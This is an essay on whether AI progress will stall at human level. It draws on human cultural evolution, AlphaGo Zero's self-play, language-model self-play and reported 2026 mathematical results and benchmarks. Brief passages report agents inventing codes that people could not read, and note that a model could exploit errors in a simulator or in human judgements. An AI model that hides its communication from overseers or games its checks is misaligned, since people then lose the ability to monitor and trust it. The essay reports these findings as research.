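People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years, with little change to their brains. Nate Soares and others see this as a precedent for AI. In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes capable in many new fields while the training meant to keep it safe stops working.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the precedent doesn't apply. Most animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one in 10,000 of these survives in culture, culture still accumulates about 100,000 updates per generation, while evolution makes one. The figures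 are rough guesses, and an update to a brain isn't equivalent to a generation of natural selection, but the gap is so large that the comparison could be badly wrong and still support the point.

Pope thinks the sudden human advance came from removing this bottleneck. AI developers have no similar bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to growth in what each generation could learn from, and sees no reason to expect AI to become suddenly more general without similar growth in its training data. This resembles the plateau argument, but Pope allows that progress could still be fast if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own new data.

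Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's history. He thinks other animals could already pass on more than their young could learn, so they were not held back by a lack of capacity to pass things on. The crucial change may have been symbolic language, which would have made existing ways of communicating far more effective. Kulveit compares this to an old telephone line, which can carry much more information than a voice call uses. Adding a modem at each end suddenly increases how much information is sent, without any change to the wire. Pope replied that the channels other animals use were already roughly full, and that humans greatly increased the amount and quality of what the next generation could learn from.

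The dispute matters for AI because a change in method could produce a jump in ability that nobody would predict from the amount of data. The animal experiments don't settle the dispute. They show that chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn a solution from a trained companion, but not why they rarely accumulate improvements in the wild.

Byrnes objects that Pope concentrates on how people transmit ideas and neglects how they choose between them. In his view, progress needs new evidence, but judgement drives and directs it, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to predict AI progress from the amount of data alone, since Swanson made progress without collecting new data.

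Whichever account of human history is right, AI systems don't face the same limits. People age, die and spend years teaching their successors, while developers can copy a trained model in full. In the earlier calculation, 15 people who shared their discoveries needed about six generations to find five steps, which is 150 years if a generation lasts 25. If 15 copies of a model could do a generation's work in a month, they would need about six months. The speedup would be much smaller in a field such as medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years.

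## Go programs trained with and without human games

The plateau argument is based on the assumption that a system that has absorbed human knowledge will struggle to go beyond it. Go allows a direct test of this, because researchers have built one program that started from records of human games and another that started from the rules alone.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. No computer can check every possible game, so a strong program must be good at choosing which moves to consider and estimating which positions are promising.

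### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo two neural networks for these judgements. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning. The other was trained on games the program had played against itself and learned to predict the winner. A search procedure used both networks to look several moves ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

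AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, never saw a human game. It had a single network that began with random settings, so it began by playing random moves. It improved through self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The loop works as follows:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates who will win on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
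2. The program explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, but also tries moves it has neglected.
3. It chooses a move based on how many of the continuations began with each one.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the results of the search and its estimates move closer to the actual result.
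6. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over and plays the next 25,000 games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search then tries A 400 times, B 1,000 times and C 200 times, or 25%, 62.5% and 12.5% of the tries. Training makes the network more likely to suggest B in similar positions, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves.

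Training by self-play can start from random moves because even a terrible game of Go has a winner, and the opponent is always about as good as the program. A language model, by contrast, usually learns nothing from a mathematics problem if all its attempts fail.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first been trained on human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

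*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program's training as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. But the program needed a great deal of practice. It played 4.9 million games in the first three days, while a person playing ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

### Openings it found and dropped

Go players have worked out standard sequences of moves, called joseki, for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of them. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals. It later switched to a previously unknown variation.

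The program also learned some skills in a different order from people. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory. But it took much longer to learn ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, although people learn them early. The order in which people learn Go probably depends partly on how they see the board and teach one another, as well as on the game itself.

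DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used the same approach for chess and other games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, though the network had never seen a human game. Some human knowledge of chess therefore seems to come from the game itself rather than from tradition, much as people who invented numerals separately arrived at similar systems because they faced similar problems. The overlap between human and machine concepts may be only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

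### Better at predicting people, worse at playing

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human players. They then measured how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had made.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated people | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| Self-play | 3 days | 49.0% |
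| Self-play, larger network | 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained to imitate human players predicted their moves best, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Imitation training rewards a network for predicting people's mistakes as well as their good moves, whereas self-play rewards only winning. The paper says that the imitating network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but it reports a higher error for that network (0.207) than for the smaller self-play network (0.177).

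This comparison doesn't show that human games hold a program back. The imitating network learned from amateurs and never practised against itself afterwards. The 100–0 match doesn't show this either, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the version it beat. When Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same games, the new one was stronger by about 1,200 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

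AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It also used hand-chosen board features, so its 89–11 defeat by AlphaGo Zero can't be attributed to the human games alone. Its 60–0 record against professionals matters more for the plateau argument, because it shows that a program can start from human knowledge and still go far beyond it if it then has a good way to practise.

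### What professionals learned from the programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They compared each move with the choice of KataGo, another program stronger than any person. If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the difference of 3.

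The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other strong programs appeared. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs, the move that first departed from a known sequence was on average 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse, even though other moves had improved by 0.6 points. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

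To test whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Professionals had evidently learned something more general than a list of moves. Some may still have copied another program's choice or KataGo's second-best move, and the study can't rule out the effects of other changes in professional Go at the time. But the timing is hard to explain without the programs. Players seem to have been capable of better moves for decades but, like the children who could bend a hook after watching an adult, needed an example.

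In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining patterns for fitting human games too well.

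In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square a grandmaster had chosen in the first place. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, so after this apparent waste of time AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 patterns, did no better on three, and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny and the lesson may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A control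 group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to show whether the players had learned the patterns themselves.

These studies don't show whether people would keep using an idea from a machine once the machine was gone. The experiment in which computer programs taught people to accept early losses provides better evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues report that 90% of the first people to learn from others chose a program as their teacher. By the last generation, every participant's chain of teachers led back to a program. But the lead of the groups that began with programs over the all-human groups fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

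Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people will keep a machine's discovery only if they would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily, and can see that it works better. Many discoveries will not be easy to learn. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given biologists new intuitions.

### What Go supplies

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers gave it the rules, a scoring method and a network suited to a grid, and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They also built its learning method, which drew on decades of research. The program rebuilt people's knowledge of how to play Go well, but the knowledge needed to build the program came from people.

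Much of the program's success depended on the rules of Go, which never change and determine exactly which position follows each move. The program could therefore explore 1,600 continuations without any error about what would happen. Few real problems can be simulated this accurately. If a simulator of a business or a patient were right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 61% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right (0.99⁵⁰). A program that practised against such a simulator might also learn to exploit its errors.

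A game of Go also ends with an undisputed winner. In a field without one, such as moral philosophy, a system that practised by arguing with itself might only learn to persuade itself. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, but those fields have no built-in opponent, so somebody has to supply problems hard enough to learn from.

### Self-play for language models

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set and solve puzzles about short programs in Python, a common programming language. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add three, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python then checks the answer.

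The model also earns a reward for setting useful puzzles. A puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. The model therefore has to set harder puzzles as it improves, just as a Go program playing itself faces an opponent that improves with it.

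Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. After training, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, without practising on any mathematics problems written by people. Its average of 50.4% across the two subjects was 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had trained on human problems.

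The human problems still had some value. That rival trained on 57,000 of them and scored 41.6% in mathematics, while another model trained on 484,000 scored 45.8%. The method's gains also depended heavily on the model it started with, rising from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human problems.

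"Zero" means something different here than in Go, because the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the researchers wrote the instructions for setting each kind of puzzle. A network with random settings can finish a game of Go, but it would almost never write a working Python program, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Zhao and colleagues scored only one answer per problem, so their results can't show whether the practice gave the models new abilities.

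Python can check whether an answer is right, but not whether the puzzle was worth solving. A model rewarded for difficulty could fill its training with programs that are hard to follow and teach it little else. The improvement in mathematics is good evidence that this didn't happen here, but the researchers needed problems written by people to measure that improvement.

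## What language models did in 2026, beyond human results and short of them

The plateau argument depends on the premise that models are not much better than people at making discoveries. Until 2026 there was little evidence either way outside games, because language models had discovered little that experts considered important. In 2026 they solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but on several other kinds of task they matched skilled people or did worse.

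Language models advanced quickly in mathematics in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that OpenAI announced on 20 May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time a model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In June the best model still answered only six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly in a test called First Proof, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

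### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by at most about 550 at that size, and gives a similar guarantee for every larger number.

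On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without a paper.

People still had to make sure that the code proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how they did this within a day. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran the checks again and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed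 and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge and Claude built on older work. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems based on polynomials, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary argument. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, or how many times over a function equals zero at a point. For example, x² has multiplicity two at zero because both x² and its derivative are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense, so the argument had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

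*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude suggested a long chain of theta lifts, a known way to turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link standing in for one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed √X links, so a sum up to one million would need 1,000. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and has said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics they used.

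The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks many people have given Claude too much of the credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt gives him some support, since Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis and had produced only a smaller result as a by-product. But Claude may have improved between August and November, and Alpöge also had a useful idea from OpenAI's October results that nobody had in August. We can't tell how much each of these changes contributed.

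People may not have been far behind. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft of about 900 pages without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says it has a number of problems and is far from ready. If it can be repaired, people could have resolved the hypothesis without AI, though few expected that. Professional forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year.

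### Hundreds of results from one model

OpenAI's results from October are better evidence about what a model can do with little guidance. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

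*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, some of which a program might find by trying many cases. About two-fifths (42%) of the results had complete Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't confirm how little help the model had with the rest.

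Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on an ordinary subscription service and cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts took as much time and money as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours and roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. By comparison, few mathematicians resolve one long-standing problem in a year.

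The list contained only problems that people had not yet solved, though some had probably received little attention. The model made no reported progress on about 91% of them, but this doesn't mean it was worse than people at mathematics.

Two later results were at least as important. On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm grows manageably with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes finding one as one of the two big open problems in optimization, and OpenAI solved the other on the same day.

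On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as spinning a ball keeps every point of its axis on the axis. The paper gives an example that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Models evidently don't need a guide like Alpöge for every major result, though Marcus may be right that the Riemann proof needed one.

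### Where models matched people or fell short

The table gives four results from outside research mathematics.

| Task | AI result | Human comparison | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | 0.26 points per question behind | Ten professional forecasters | What happens, often months later |
| Paid freelance projects | At least as good in 41.3% | The professional who did the project | People who compare the results |
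| Choosing the better research proposal | Agreed with experts on 60% | About 77% | Experts' opinions |
| Easy questions, with consistent answers required | 86% | Easy for most people | Known answers |

Forecasting comes closest to showing the predicted plateau. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie. The AI team had been 20 points behind in spring 2025, caught up by spring 2026, and then stayed level. But two seasons are not much evidence of a lasting plateau. Both teams may also be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case even a much better forecaster would score only slightly higher.

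The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have already paid a professional to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Human level on this measure is probably nearer 50% than 100%, because two equally good professionals would each win half the time if the judges never called a tie. Still, a model that does well on average may be of little use to a client who can't tell in advance which projects it will get wrong.

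Models did worst at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of judgement, since experts often disagree about which research will succeed.

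In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Lapses at that rate can do a lot of damage in a long project. The exam probably makes models look worse than everyday questions would, because Kelly's team started from questions that some model had already got wrong.

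### Whether automatic checking explains the pattern

One explanation is that models do best where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, fears that this reliance on checking limits what the October results mean. He says they could be a real step towards general intelligence or could come from a clever use of Lean that works nowhere else. Williams thinks models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

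Research proposals fit this explanation well. Nobody can quickly check whether a proposal would have led to a useful result, and models judge proposals badly.

Forecasting fits too, because outcomes are a slow and noisy check on forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The second forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. If we score both forecasters by squared error, we need more than 300 such questions to show reliably that the first is better. Lean can check that many short proofs in far less time than most forecasts take to come true, and luck doesn't affect the results.

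The freelance projects fit less well, because the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months even though people have to judge the designs, videos and reports that agents produce. Some of that rise may come from progress in programming, which computers can check and which helps with many other kinds of digital work. Developers can also train a model on people's judgements, or on another model's imitation of them, though a model can exploit these more easily than it can exploit Lean.

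Visual questions are the clearest exception. A computer can check their answers against a key, but they accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. A checker can't do much for a model that has misread the picture. The October results are a partial exception in the other direction. More than half had no complete Lean proof, so the model could write sound arguments in ordinary mathematical language, though OpenAI may well have used a checker to train it.

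Easy and reliable checking therefore seems to help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee good performance and isn't always necessary for it. Written knowledge may matter as much. Mathematicians write down nearly everything a reader needs to follow a proof, but people seldom describe how they recognize a shape or decide that a research idea is promising.

### Whether models build on one another's finds

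People got as far as they did partly by accumulating discoveries. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tested whether a group of four small models could do the same. Each model solved problems independently, and the group kept a solution only if the other three models all judged it correct. The models then ranked the remaining solutions by qualities such as clarity, stored the best in a shared memory, and trained on them after collecting 1,024.

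Requiring all three judges to agree helps keep wrong solutions out of the shared memory. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and each judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the judges make independent mistakes, all three will accept 73% of the right solutions (0.9³) but only 3% of the wrong ones (0.3³), so about 96% of the solutions in the shared memory will be right.

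The models' average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points. They finished 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best method in which a model learned alone. When Zhuang removed the judging step, the group averaged 37.8% instead of 54.8%. That was below the 41.5% the four models had averaged before they started, so they apparently taught one another their mistakes. These results are good evidence of a ratchet effect, but the models were catching up with what people already knew. The best of them solved only about 10% of the problems from a school mathematics competition.

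In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would invent a language. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see its symptoms, and the other had the treatment instructions, which changed every round. Each character in a message took one second of the available time. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds each, using three models. The limit was either 2,000 or 150 characters, and in some games the agents could talk freely between some of the rounds.

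Agents with plenty of time kept using English, but those with a tight time limit and a chance to talk between rounds developed short codes that people could not understand. Average perplexity, which measures how badly a model of English predicts a text, rose from 320 to 1,700. The agents could also combine parts of their codes into new expressions and understand them.

Some weaker models never invented a code under the same conditions but could learn an existing one by watching messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which other agents had agreed on meanings. They resembled the children who could copy a hook but not invent one. The comparison with deaf pupils in Managua is much looser, because the pupils had no shared language to start from. The agents already knew English and could plan their code in it, so their task was closer to inventing a shorthand.

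Other groups of models produced few new ideas. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which three copies of a model talked to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. The researchers ran three of these conversations with each of five models. They turned the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far the conversation moved, on a scale where 0 means no change in meaning and 1 means the texts are unrelated. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten, although the models kept using new words.

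None of the 13 remedies tested, which included different instructions, mixed groups of models and occasional outside disturbances, reliably helped. Making one model choose its words more randomly expanded its vocabulary 36-fold but reduced the movement in meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made separate conversations differ more, but mainly because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense. A single model that kept reading its own output showed a similar pattern, so the problem wasn't only due to models agreeing too readily with each other.

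Kong and colleagues found that discussions on Reddit covered a wider range of meanings than the models' conversations, even when matched by topic and length. The comparison is not quite fair, because people on Reddit read, work and talk to others between posts, while the models received almost no outside input. The models also had nothing to find out, whereas Zhuang's group had problems to solve and a way to reject bad answers, and the agents with the alien knew at once whether a treatment had worked. Together the three studies suggest that models can accumulate discoveries when something tests their ideas, but tend to repeat themselves otherwise.

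The best example of accumulation in 2026 involved people as well as models. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result from an OpenAI model, published on 6 October, which used a determinant (a number calculated from a grid of other numbers) in the manner of Stepanov. Alpöge, a mathematician at another company, saw what the idea might lead to. By 16 November he and Claude had turned it into a full proof, with Claude doing much of the work.

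People will take longer to absorb the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several models, but it doesn't fully prove 13 of the statements it relies on. People have started to get simpler versions to work with. Five days after the original Lean proof, a version appeared with only 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original's length, and Rubinstein has checked it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the October papers could use their ideas for all sorts of new things. If they leave that work to AI, the discoveries may accumulate among models without people learning them.

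People who rely on AI may also produce less variety for others to build on. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of people who learned skills from one another. In one group, AI did most of the work, which halved people's average error and the differences between them. In the other, AI only gave advice, which reduced errors by 20% and differences by 5%. The first group performed better at the start, but the second overtook it after 18 generations because its greater variety occasionally produced an outstanding performer. The researchers chose these percentages to illustrate the two kinds of use, so the result shows how such a loss could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

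### Surpassing people and doing without their inheritance

A system can go beyond what people have achieved and still depend on what they passed on, as the Riemann proof does. The proof relies on Mathlib, Stepanov's approach, theta lifts and enough other published results for Rubinstein to have started a census of them. Mathematicians also supplied the October problems by finding the questions, stating them precisely and deciding that they were worth answering. Every language model in 2026 still relied on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games.

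Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test that removes a little of what a model learns from human culture. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to work out the theory itself, whereas present models can explain it because their training data describes it.

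Most of the pieces of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realized that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. Riemann had worked out a geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and two Italian mathematicians had since developed the methods of calculation the theory needed. Einstein only began to learn these methods in 1912, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, so a model trained on both the physics and the mathematics might have an advantage. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's theory gave the right figure, so the model could use it to check its answer.

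If a model passed, it would have made one of the greatest discoveries in physics without having read the answer, which would be strong evidence against the idea that models can only recombine what people have already concluded. It wouldn't show that a model could do without culture, since the model would start with nearly everything Einstein had. The people running the test would have to avoid giving hints. Asking for a theory in which gravity bends space and time would give away much of the solution, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would tell the model where to look.

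A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911. Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues have trained a family of small models called Ranke-4B only on historical text, with cut-off dates from 1913 onward. They built the models to help historians study how people of the time saw the world, not to make discoveries in physics. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while Qwen3, the modern model whose design they used, learned from 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model trained on so little text might fail to find general relativity because it had never become good at physics. Researchers could test for this by training a second model on the same amount of modern text, with every trace of some recent discovery removed, and seeing whether it could make that discovery. They would also have to date old text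 carefully, since a modern introduction to a nineteenth-century book could reveal the answer.
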